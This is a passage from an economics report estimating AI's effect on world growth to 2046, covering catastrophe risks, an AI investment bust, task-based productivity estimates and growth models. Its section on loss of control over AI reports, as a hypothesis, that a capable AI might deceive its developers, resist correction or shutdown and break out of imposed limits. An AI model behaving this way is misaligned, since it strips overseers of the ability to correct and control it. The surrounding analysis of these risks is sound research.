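The influenza pandemic of 1918–20 killed about 2% of the world's people. Barro ranked it the fourth-worst economic event since 1870, with 13 national depressions, according to Marketplace (2009). Its economic effects are hard to separate from those of the First World War. Barro, Ursúa and Weng tried to do so in 2020 by comparing countries with different death rates from flu and from combat, and concluded that the flu reduced GDP per person in a typical country by about 6%.

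*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani et al., 2021) fitted a statistical distribution to four centuries of epidemics to estimate how often a pandemic as severe as that of 1918 should occur. It found an annual chance of 0.3% to 1.9%, depending on the period, which implies a 6% to 32% chance over twenty years. A repeat of 1918 by 2046 is therefore quite plausible, but a 6% loss of output would fall short of a collapse.

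A disease much deadlier than Covid could shrink world output again. With a labour share of 0.6, the deaths of 16% of workers would cut output by 10% if nothing else changed. But people also change their behaviour during a pandemic. Covid killed well under 1% of the world's population, yet world output in 2020 was about 6% lower than it would have been with ordinary growth, mainly because people stayed at home and governments closed businesses. A disease that killed 5% of those it infected might keep power-station and food workers at home too, and then the economic damage would be much greater than the deaths alone would cause.

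Such a disease might be engineered. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median specialist in biological risks gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave 0.8%. If that risk were spread evenly over the century, much less than half of it would fall before 2046, but better biological tools could bring it forward.

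Forecasts made during a disaster can also be too gloomy. In June 2020 the World Bank expected world output to fall by 5.2% that year, but it fell by about 3%.

### Loss of control over AI

Some researchers fear that developers will build AI systems that are more capable than people and pursue goals nobody intended. For almost any goal, a system would be more likely to succeed if it had more resources and no one could switch it off. It would therefore have a reason to deceive its developers and resist correction. If companies and governments had already given such systems control of factories, networks and weapons, people might be unable to take it back.

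In the same 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.38%. Months of debate among the participants did little to narrow the gap.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues, examined why people disagree about the danger from AI. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent weeks reading and debating. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The two groups differed less about what AI would do in the next few years than about how the world works. The sceptics thought that large changes usually take longer than enthusiasts expect and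 that people would respond to danger as it appeared. They also thought that killing everyone is extremely difficult, so claiming it will happen this century requires very strong evidence.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that an AI system becomes powerful only when people put it in charge of something important. Companies are slow to do this where mistakes could do serious harm, and regulators often stop them. That leaves time to add monitoring, limits on access and other protections that work even if the system's goals are wrong. On this view, safety depends more on ordinary engineering and law than on giving a superhuman AI the right goals.

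This argument is persuasive for hospitals and power stations, where adoption is slow. It is weaker for software, where companies deploy new systems within weeks, and for a system that breaks out of the limits its developers set. The worried side's case also has a weakness, because it depends on several steps going wrong in succession, and no past event shows how likely each one is.

All these forecasts predate the latest AI models and run to 2100. If the danger is greatest when AI first surpasses people, how much of the risk falls before 2046 depends on when that happens.

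Extinction would take output to zero. If people lost control of AI but survived, the effect on GDP would be uncertain, because machines might keep producing a great deal even if people received little of it.

### An AI investment bust

AI could also cause a recession if its returns disappoint investors. The investment boom is large enough to make this a real risk to growth in the next few years, but such a recession is a different kind of event from a catastrophe.

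In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank described the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In circular financing, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company, which then spends the money on the chip maker's products. If one company in the circle runs short of money, its suppliers lose a customer and an investment. Share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures despite recent falls.

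The IMF gave a similar warning in October, Hou (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It said that if investors came to doubt that AI would be profitable, investment could fall sharply, share prices could drop and credit could tighten, which could also affect countries that supply the equipment.

The direct effect on output would be modest. If AI spending equal to 1% of world GDP disappeared in one year and nothing replaced it, world growth would fall from 3.2% to about 2.2%. The larger danger is that losses would spread to banks, pension funds and households, which would then spend less on everything else.

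The 2009 recession gives a rough idea of a bad outcome. If output falls by 1.8% in a year instead of growing by 3.2%, the world ends up 4.8% poorer than expected. Even if permanent, that loss would lower average growth over twenty years by only about 0.25 percentage points. The three global recessions between 1970 and 2000 were milder. Total output still grew, by 1.1% in 1975, 0.4% in 1982 and 1.3% in 1991.

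A bust could cause a collapse only if it set off a banking crisis like that of the 1930s, which governments would try to prevent. Kose and colleagues attribute the strong recovery after 2009 to prompt, coordinated support. Many governments now have larger debts, so they could probably do less next time.

AI could still transform the economy after an investment bust. Investors in a transformative technology can lose money because they build too much too soon or because competition passes the gains on to customers.

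### Growth and catastrophe from one technology

In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 2025), Wynne and Derr plot US GDP per person since 1870 and extend it to 2050 along four paths. On the first, AI keeps growth at its historical rate. On the second, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to productivity growth for ten years, which makes Americans a few thousand dollars a year richer by 2050. The other two are a benign singularity, in which ever-smarter machines end scarcity and output shoots up, and human extinction, in which output falls to zero.

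In *Who's right about AI*, the journalist John Thornhill called the chart a startling one for a central bank to publish. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, objects that neither extreme line comes from a model or even a spreadsheet. This is true, and Wynne and Derr call both lines hypothetical and saw little evidence for either. AI has improved a great deal since they wrote, but the chart still doesn't show how likely the extremes are.

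A forecast that averages several scenarios can mislead. Suppose, purely as an example, that the world has an 85% chance of baseline growth to 2046, a 10% chance of 30% growth every year and a 5% chance of extinction. The average outcome is 21 times today's output, although the most likely outcome is 1.88 times. The extinction risk barely changes the average, because extinction subtracts at most today's output and its expected growth, while explosive growth multiplies output 190-fold.

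The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much of this risk people should accept. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% annual chance of extinction. Society can stop using it at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk. If it continues for *T* years, expected welfare is

*e*^(−0.01*T*) × *u*(*c* × *e*^(0.10*T*))

where *c* is today's consumption per person, *u* is the value people get from it, and the first term is the chance of surviving.

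Another year of AI raises people's consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing them. Continuing makes sense as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times annual consumption, because at ten times, the 1% risk would cancel out the 10% gain. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about six times annual consumption, so continuing makes sense at first. That multiple rises as people get richer, and they should stop when it reaches ten.

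When they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling is worth as much as the last, they should continue for 40 years, which would make consumption 55 times as high but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. In that case, even infinite consumption would be worth only a limited amount more than today's, so it cannot justify a large risk of death.

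After twenty years on the first path, in 2046, consumption would be 7.4 times today's, but there would be an 18% probability that nobody was left alive. These figures follow from the rates Jones chose for the example and are not forecasts. The model also assumes that one authority can stop AI at any time, whereas in practice companies and governments compete, and each may expect the others to carry on. Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also cures diseases and lengthens lives, because both the possible gain and the possible loss are then years of life.

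## Estimates built up from the tasks AI can do

Many economists estimate AI's effect on growth from the individual tasks people do at work. They work out which tasks AI can speed up, how many of those tasks firms could automate profitably, and how much that would save. Most of their central estimates are between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year. Nearly all the estimates are for rich countries, and most cover roughly the next ten years.

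### Hulten's theorem and the task formula

The basic formula is

gain in TFP = share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect × share of those tasks worth automating × average cost saving

This method follows from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. When an activity becomes slightly cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by the cost saving times the activity's share of GDP.

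Suppose people in a small economy work 1,000 hours a week and spend 50 of those hours translating documents. AI cuts translation time by 20%, which frees 10 hours for other work. In a competitive economy, an extra hour is worth about the same in every activity, because firms would otherwise have moved workers already. The 10 hours are 1% of all hours, so they add about 1% to output. The formula gives the same answer: 5% × 20% = 1%.

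Economists can estimate the gain from the size of the activity and the size of the saving. They don't need to know what people will do with the time they save, because an extra hour is worth about the same in every activity. This works as long as markets are reasonably competitive and the saving is too small to change what an hour is worth in other activities.

AI mainly saves labour, but a task also uses offices, computers and other capital. Economists therefore usually multiply the labour saving by labour's share of the task's cost.

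### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to the United States. He first circulated the paper in 2024, and most later estimates borrow its method. He took his inputs from other researchers' work:

- AI can substantially speed up tasks that account for about 20% of GDP. This comes from a study that rated American work tasks against the abilities of language models.
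- Firms will find it profitable to use AI in 23% of those tasks. This comes from a study of computer vision, which compared the cost of a system with the wages it would save.
- AI saves 27% of the labour cost. This is the average from two experiments. In one, an AI assistant raised the output of customer service workers by 14%, and in the other, ChatGPT cut the time that professionals needed for a piece of writing by 40%.
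- Labour accounts for 53.5% of the cost of the affected tasks.

Multiplying these gives

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

so TFP rises by 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The product of the first two inputs is 4.6%, which means that AI changes less than a twentieth of the economy's work in a decade. An early draft used a labour share of 57% and arrived at 0.71%.

Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high. The experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn, such as writing a short document, but many other tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success. Assuming smaller savings on those harder tasks lowered the draft's estimate to below 0.53% over ten years.

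### Why Aghion and Bunel's estimate is ten times as large

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula and got 0.68 percentage points a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* (web page, updated November 2026) compares the two calculations. The last column of the table, added for this report, shows how much each input contributes to the gap between the two estimates, in logarithms because the inputs multiply.

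| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 | 100% |

The share of tasks that AI can affect makes the most difference. Using 60% with Acemoglu's other inputs would triple his estimate to 0.2 percentage points a year. The 60% figure comes from a study that rated the abilities workers use, such as memory and reasoning, instead of their individual tasks. It put the affected share at about 60% in the United States and 68% in the United Kingdom. But the study didn't weight tasks by their share of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assumed that the affected share of tasks would be similar to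 the affected share of GDP. Another study, which rated tasks one by one, found 18.5% for advanced economies, close to Acemoglu's figure.

Aghion and Bunel have a stronger case than Acemoglu on the share worth automating. Acemoglu's 23% is based on current costs, so using it for a ten-year forecast means assuming that AI will not get cheaper. Computing costs had been falling by about 22% a year, and at that rate the share would reach about 50% in ten years. If costs halved every year, it would reach about 80%.

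The difference in cost savings comes mostly from one experiment, in which programmers finished a task in 56% less time with AI. Acemoglu left it out because the task was so narrow. Aghion and Bunel's estimates of the gain range from 0.07 percentage points a year, using the lowest value for every input, to 1.24 using the highest.

In a 2026 MIT Stone Center paper, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues estimate the gains from AI over the six years to 2030. They assume a labour share of 60%, about the US level. AI adds 0.12 points a year to TFP growth in their modest scenario and 0.51 points in their substantial one. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, firms use it for those tasks 60% of the time, and the cost falls by 55% wherever they use it. TFP then rises by 13.4% in six years, or 2.1 points a year, about thirty times Acemoglu's estimate.

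### Other estimates on the same scale

Some studies report TFP and others report labour productivity, which is output per hour or per worker. Labour productivity rises by more than TFP because firms invest more when investment becomes more productive. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), which collects many of the published estimates, reports that Aghion and Bunel use a long-run ratio of about 1.5 between the two. The table below uses this ratio to convert TFP gains into output growth.

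Estimates from 2023 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because they rely on evidence about much weaker AI. Goldman Sachs said in 2023 that AI could raise US labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 points a year for ten years, once about half of businesses had adopted it. It assumed that AI could replace up to a quarter of current work, not counting outdoor or physical jobs. It estimated that AI could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years, or 0.7 points a year. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek gave a higher US figure in the same year. They reasoned that if AI made people 30% more productive at mental work, which makes up 60% of the economy, output would rise by 18% over ten years. They added one point a year for faster innovation.

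*Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, OECD, 2024) estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) reviewed several estimates and put the range at 0.3 to 0.7 points. Antonin Bergeaud, writing for the European Central Bank in 2024, estimated 0.3 points for the euro area.

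The OECD's most detailed country estimates come from *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), which assumes that AI makes people 30% more productive in the tasks it affects. Its three scenarios differ in how quickly firms bring AI into their core business. AI spreads as electricity did in the slow scenario, as computers and the internet did in the medium one, and as mobile phones did in the fast one. Across these scenarios, between 30% and about 60% of firms in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany use AI this way by 2034, compared with between 15% and 50% in France, Italy and Japan.

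The gain from AI depends on a country's mix of industries as well as on adoption. AI can affect 50% to 80% of tasks in finance, software and professional services, but only about 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction. The five most affected industries make up about a quarter of the US economy and about 15% of Japan's and Italy's. The estimated gain in labour productivity growth is therefore higher in the United States and the United Kingdom, at 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year, than in Italy and Japan, at 0.2 to 0.8 points. These gains would be large for rich countries. G7 productivity growth averaged only 0.6% a year from 2014 to 2023, according to the OECD figure quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026).

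The estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, is closer to Acemoglu's. In 2025 the group estimated that AI would make US GDP 1.5% larger in 2035 than it would otherwise be, almost 3% larger by 2055 and 3.7% larger by 2075. Its researchers think AI could substantially affect 40% of GDP, but they use the same 23% for the share of tasks worth automating. The boost to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and falls below 0.04 points after 2055, so AI raises the level of GDP but has little lasting effect on its growth rate.

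An IMF study of Europe by Misch and colleagues, also from 2025, put the gain at about 1% over five years. In its preferred scenario, Luxembourg gains 2%, more than four times as much as Romania, because a larger share of its people work in offices. If the same pattern holds worldwide, estimates for rich countries are too high for the world as a whole.

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, applied the same framework to data on how people use Claude. *AI Economics* (2026) reports a result of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. People probably choose Claude for the tasks it does well, so the savings on those tasks may not apply to the rest of their work.

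| Estimate | Economy | Period | Published gain | Extra output growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 (history) | United States | Ten years after wide adoption | 1.5 points, labour productivity | 1.5 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 (history) | World | Ten years | 7% more GDP | 0.7 |
| Baily and colleagues, 2023 (history) | United States | Ten years | 18% more output, plus 1 point a year | 2.8 |
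| Acemoglu, 2024 (history) | United States | Ten years | 0.07 points, TFP | 0.1 |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 (history) | Advanced economies | Ten years | 0.68 points, TFP | 1.0 |
| OECD, 2024 (history) | United States | Ten years | 0.25–0.6 points, TFP | 0.4–0.9 |
| Bergeaud, 2024 (history) | Euro area | Ten years | 0.3 points, TFP | 0.5 |
| OECD, 2025 | United States and United Kingdom | To 2034 | 0.4–1.3 points, labour productivity | 0.4–1.3 |
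| OECD, 2025 | Italy and Japan | To 2034 | 0.2–0.8 points, labour productivity | 0.2–0.8 |
| IMF, 2025 | Europe | Five years | 1% in total, TFP | 0.3 |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | United States | To 2035 | 1.5% more GDP | 0.15 |
| Anthropic | United States | Ten years | 0.7–1.8 points, labour productivity | 0.7–1.8 |
| IMF, April 2026 | World | Medium term | 0.1–0.8 points, GDP growth | 0.1–0.8 |
| Korinek and colleagues, 2026 | Labour share as in the US | Six years to 2030 | 0.12, 0.51 or 2.1 points, TFP | 0.2, 0.8 or 3.2 |
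| OECD, December 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | 0.2–0.6 points, productivity | 0.2–0.6 |

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement in this research to economists' differing views on how much human labour AI can replace. Studies that let AI take over nearly all work produce growth rates of 18% or more, but they simulate the whole economy instead of using this formula.

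The economist Jonathan Haskel and his co-authors reached similar results by estimating AI's contribution from trends in investment in software, data and research, rather than from tasks. MS2Discovery's *Distinguished Visiting Speaker AI as an Innovation* gives their central estimate as up to one percentage point a year in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe.

### Adding the estimates to world growth

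If the whole world gained as much as Goldman Sachs expected for the United States, growth would rise from 3.2% to 4.7% for ten years. If it then returned to 3.2%, it would average 3.9% over the twenty years, and output in 2046 would be 2.17 times today's, compared with 1.88 times without the gain.

Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, which has the largest figure in the table, would raise world growth to about 6.4%. That is more than a percentage point below 7.6%, and the scenario lasts only six years. If growth were 3.2% in the other fourteen years, it would average 4.1% over the twenty. Even if the extreme scenario continued for all twenty years, output would be 3.4 times today's, compared with 4.3 times at 7.6% growth.

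These calculations are generous because they assume that every country gains as much as a rich one. If advanced economies gained 1.3 points, the top of the OECD's range for the G7, and the rest of the world gained half as much, world growth would rise by 0.9 points to 4.1%. The calculations also assume that the 3.2% baseline includes none of AI's benefits, although that rate partly reflects a steady flow of new technologies in the past.

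### Why the formula fails for large changes

Hulten's theorem is an approximation that becomes less accurate as the change gets bigger. Suppose AI makes people 10% more productive in half of all work. The cost of that work falls by 9.1%, so the theorem gives a gain of 4.5%. The exact gain is between 4.8% and 4.9% under two common assumptions about how tasks combine, so the error is small.

If AI makes people ten times as productive in that half, the cost falls by 90% and the formula gives a gain of 45%. The exact answer now depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If the economy needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, each unit of output takes 0.55 hours instead of one, and output rises by 82%. Even if AI cut the time for its half to zero, output would only double. If the elasticity is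 one, output rises by a factor of the square root of ten, an increase of 216%.

A related problem affects the experiments that supply the cost savings. Filippucci, Gal and Schief point out in *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”* that a worker who needs 40% less time for a task can do 67% more tasks in an hour (1/0.6 = 1.67). Earlier studies treated this as a 40% gain. Correcting this raises the average gain across seven experiments from 37% to 57%. It would also raise Acemoglu's average saving from 27% to about 41%, and his ten-year gain from 0.66% to 1.0%. But the full 67% counts only if there is demand for all the extra output. If people want the same amount as before, the economy gains only the time saved.

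Limited demand can also reduce the gains from AI across whole industries. If software becomes much cheaper but people don't buy much more of it, they spend a smaller share of their income on software and a larger share on services such as care, where productivity grows slowly. Economists call this Baumol's growth disease, and the OECD's 2024 model allows for it. Filippucci and colleagues show that growth would be even lower if workers could not leave the fast-growing industries, because prices there would fall so far.

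### What the formula leaves out

Most of the evidence is several years old. The seven experiments ran between 2020 and 2023, and the OECD's G7 study uses ratings of what language models could do in 2023. Its "expanded capabilities" scenarios assume better software around those models, but not more capable models. AI has improved greatly since then, so these estimates mainly describe what would happen if firms gradually adopted the AI of 2023.

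Updating the first two inputs would not be enough to reach 7.6% growth. If AI affected every task and was always worth using, but still saved 40% of the labour cost, Aghion and Bunel's formula would give

1 × 1 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.23

That is a TFP gain of 23% over ten years, or about 2.1 points a year. For output to grow by 7.6% a year, TFP growth would have to be about 3.3 points higher than it is now. To raise it that much for twenty years, AI would have to make the average worker about three times as productive at every task. It would have to do much of the work by itself, whereas most of the experiments measured how much it helped people do the work.

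The formula also treats a cost saving as a one-time event. Jones and Tonetti argue that when automation is gradual, a firm switches from workers to machines when they cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving much faster than people do. If a task makes up 1% of the economy's costs and the machines that do it become 20% cheaper each year, this adds about 0.2 percentage points to productivity growth in the first year. The gains continue for years, although they shrink if the task's share of total costs falls.

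These estimates also leave out new kinds of work. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the four ways Acemoglu says AI could raise productivity: taking over tasks, helping people with the tasks they keep, improving machines that already do a task, and creating new tasks. Acemoglu's calculation covers mainly the first two. He warns that some new tasks, such as more manipulative advertising, could make society worse off even if they add to GDP. Penn Wharton's researchers acknowledge that they leave out new products and improvements in quality.

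Faster research is probably the most important omission, because it could produce a lasting rise in the growth rate. Aghion and Bunel call their estimate a lower bound for this reason. They give the example of AI systems that predict protein structures and can propose millions of new materials. Scientists still have to make and test those materials, so Aghion and Bunel do not quantify the effect. Baily and colleagues assumed the one percentage point a year they added for innovation, rather than building it up from tasks.

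### The case for modest estimates

Defenders of the method reply that ten years is a short time for firms to change how they work. Factories had electric power long before it made them much more productive, because they kept a layout in which one central shaft drove every machine. The big gains came after the 1910s, when small motors let owners put machines wherever they were most useful. In December 2026 the OECD found that many firms are at a similar stage with AI. Fewer than 10% of people use it intensively at work every day, Xinhua reports, and most firms that have adopted it have not reorganised their business around it.

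Misch and colleagues looked only five years ahead because they thought the formula could not capture deeper changes in the economy. New industries and faster research may not add much in that time. The formula makes disagreements easier to settle, since anyone who expects a larger gain can say which input is too low and look for evidence.

Past technologies also support the modest estimates. Aghion and Bunel compared AI with two earlier technology booms. Growth during those booms included the gains from any new tasks and faster research that the technologies made possible. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8% to 3.1% a year as electricity spread in the 1920s, then fell to 1.4%. In the United States it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% with computers and the internet, then fell to 1.0%. If AI has a similar effect, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year for about a decade, close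 to the OECD's higher estimates for the G7. The comparison would be much less useful if AI could do research largely by itself, which neither electricity nor earlier computers could do.

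## What growth theory says AI could do

Most task-based estimates assume that people keep doing most of the work and nearly all of the research. Economists who drop that assumption in growth models get anything from a modest rise in growth to output that heads for infinity. The outcome depends on how cheaply machines can replace workers, how quickly ideas get harder to find, and how much the economy needs tasks that machines still can't do.

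### Machines in place of workers

Capital has diminishing returns because the workforce grows slowly. A second excavator adds little if nobody is free to drive it. If machines could do the driving and every other job, a firm could expand just by buying more of them, and twice the capital would produce twice the output. In the Cobb–Douglas function this means a capital share of one, so that *Y* = *A* × *K*, which economists call the AK model. With constant productivity, output then grows as fast as capital:

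growth = investment rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation rate

An economy that still has human workers approaches this rate as machines come to do nearly all the work.

With the earlier estimates for the world (investment of 24.6% of output, capital worth three years of output and depreciation of 5%), each unit of capital produces a third of a unit of output a year, and

0.246 × 0.333 − 0.05 = 3.2%

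Full automation at these ratios would leave growth unchanged, because capital already grows by 3.2% a year, but growth would no longer need new workers or new ideas. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses American ratios, with investment at 20% of output and capital at two and a half times annual output, which give growth of 3.0%.

For the economy to grow 30% a year, each unit of capital would have to produce (0.30 + 0.05) / 0.246, or 1.42, units of output a year, more than four times as much as now. The capital stock would then be worth about eight months of output.

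| Value of capital, in years of output | Growth if the world invests 24.6% of output | Growth if it invests 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (today) | 3.2% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 15% |
| 1 | 20% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 52% |

Cheap machine workers could raise output per unit of capital that far. Suppose a machine can do everything an average worker does, the capital share was 0.4 before automation, and firms split their capital between these machines and ordinary equipment in the most productive way. The Cobb–Douglas function then gives

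output per unit of capital = 0.33 × (yearly output per worker / cost of the machine)^0.6

If the machine costs as much as a worker produces in a year, growth is about 3%. If it costs just under six months of a worker's output, growth is 7.6%, and if it costs about one month, growth is 30%. If the machines wore out at 20% a year instead of 5%, they would have to cost about three weeks' output for growth to reach 30%.

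Software on rented chips could plausibly meet such a price for desk work. Meeting it would be much harder for a robot that can mend a roof or bathe a patient, and the formula holds only if machines can do both kinds of job. It also assumes that machines can build and install more machines without help. If they need people, land or ores that get scarcer, diminishing returns come back.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises the best-known forecasts of explosive growth for relying on the AK model. It still predicts an intelligence explosion and faster scientific progress, but far less economic growth than those forecasts. The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who reviewed several strands of the theory, are more confident that automation could accelerate growth. They find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically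 even if AI did no research.

### Why human researchers produce steady growth

AI could also raise productivity itself by doing research. In semi-endogenous growth theory, the stock of ideas grows according to

growth of *A* = *θ* × *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

*R* is research effort and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ*, which is at most one, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti set *λ* to 1 and *β* to 3, based on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* With those values, each time *A* doubles, maintaining the same growth rate takes eight times as much research effort.

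If research effort grows at a constant rate, *A* settles into growing at *λ*/*β* times that rate. Research effort that grows by 3% a year produces 1% growth in ideas. If ideas grew faster than that, new ones would get harder to find faster than research effort grew, and growth would fall back to 1%. Human researchers therefore produce steady growth as long as their numbers keep rising. If research effort grew only as fast as the world's population, ideas would grow by about 0.2% a year.

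A single boost to research raises the level of ideas but not their long-run growth rate. Suppose ideas have been growing by 1% a year and AI doubles research effort overnight. Their growth jumps to 2% and then falls back toward 1%. Compared with no boost, the stock of ideas is about 4% larger after five years, 13% larger after twenty, and 26% larger in the end.

That slow build-up explains why, even in the extreme scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030. The model lets AI automate mental work but not physical research tasks such as running experiments, and it leaves out some of the feedback from research to further automation. Korinek, Jones and colleagues therefore call the estimate a likely lower bound.

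Steady growth is hard to explain. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson points out that most models in which growth comes from within the economy produce a constant rate only if one parameter has exactly the right value. If the value is slightly higher, growth accelerates without limit, and if it is slightly lower, growth falls toward zero. The economist Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that a wide class of models has this problem. Semi-endogenous theory avoids part of it by attributing steady growth to steady population growth, and Davidson puts about 75% probability on that explanation of recent growth.

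### When feedback makes growth explode

More spending can't quickly produce more human researchers, who take decades to raise and train, but it can buy more chips. If AI did all the research, research effort could therefore grow with output. New ideas would raise output, which would fund more AI systems to do research and produce still more ideas. Until about 1880, population growth created a similar feedback loop, in which higher output supported more people, who came up with more ideas.

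Whether this loop accelerates depends on how its two sides compare. Suppose the world spends a fixed share of output on AI research, people still work in production, and capital keeps pace with output. With a capital share of 0.4, doubling *A* raises output, and so research effort, 3.2-fold. But ideas become eight times as hard to find, so research falls behind. The general condition is that growth explodes if

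feedback = *λ* / (*β* × (1 − *α*))

is greater than one. Here it is only 0.56.

When the feedback is below one, growth of output per person settles at the population growth rate multiplied by feedback / (1 − feedback). With population growth of 0.67% and feedback of 0.56, output per person grows about 0.8% a year. This is twice as fast as with human researchers whose numbers grow in line with the population, but slower than growth today, which depends on research effort that has grown faster than the population. Feedback of 0.95 would produce growth of about 13% a year. When the feedback is near one, small errors in the parameters therefore greatly change the predicted growth rate.

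Automating production also raises the feedback, by increasing capital's share of national income. With *β* at 3, the feedback exceeds one when that share is more than two thirds. If machines do all the work in both production and research, the feedback has no upper limit, and growth explodes however quickly ideas get harder to find. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones described this possibility in 2019.

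Jones and Tonetti derive a similar condition for an economy that automates its tasks gradually. In their model, better ideas improve both machines and people, but improve machines much more. Jones and Tonetti put the feedback at 0.95 if AI continues the historical pattern of American business and at 2.06 if the whole economy becomes like the computer industry.

Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* follows Aghion, Jones and Jones in distinguishing two kinds of growth explosion. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit. In the second, output becomes infinite on a definite date, as it does on Roodman's curve. Davidson lists the impossibility of infinite output among the objections to such models, but it does not show that the equations fail before growth reaches 30%.

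So far we have assumed that a dollar buys the same amount of AI research every year. In practice, better chips and software make AI research cheaper, which adds further feedback loops. The chip industry's record suggests how strong these loops could be. Transistor counts rose by about 35% a year while research effort rose by about 7%, so *λ*/*β* for chips was around 5. If AI did all the research on chips and future chips were no harder to improve than past ones, progress in chips would accelerate even on a fixed budget.

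In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several such research sectors, where progress in one speeds up research in the others. In the simplest case, with two sectors on fixed budgets, growth explodes if their values of *λ*/*β* add up to more than one. If software and hardware each have a value of 0.6, neither could sustain an explosion alone, but together they could, because each speeds up research on the other and their values add up to 1.2. If budgets can grow, higher output also pays for more research in both. Davidson and colleagues find that these loops can overcome diminishing returns with all software research automated and only a little automation elsewhere.

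Nobody has measured these returns for research done by AI. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* estimates the odds that each loop would sustain accelerating AI progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are judgements about AI progress. Faster AI progress raises GDP only if companies can turn it into things people pay for.

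### Tasks that stay scarce

A house needs foundations, walls, wiring and a roof, and free wiring doesn't make up for missing foundations. Much of the economy works this way. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest weak links, and they combine all the tasks in an economy with the equation

*Y* = (Σ *w*ᵢ × *Y*ᵢ^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

*Y*ᵢ is the output of each task, *w*ᵢ is its weight, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If *σ* is below one, output stays finite even when some tasks become unlimited and free. At *σ* = 0.5 the equation is simply

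*Y* = 1 / (*w*₁/*Y*₁ + *w*₂/*Y*₂ + …)

Take an economy in which 100 people work, spread evenly over equally important tasks, and set its output at 100. AI then does half of the tasks at no cost and without limit. The terms for those tasks drop to zero, leaving half of the original sum, so output doubles to 200. The 50 people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks and double the output of those as well, which brings the total to 400. In general, automating a share *s* of tasks multiplies output by

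1 / (1 − *s*)²

Over twenty years, world output would grow 1.88-fold at 3.2% a year and 4.33-fold at 7.6%. Reaching the higher rate would therefore require output in 2046 to be 2.3 times what it would otherwise be (4.33 / 1.88). Automating about a third of all tasks at no cost would be enough, since 1 / (1 − 0.34)² is 2.3.

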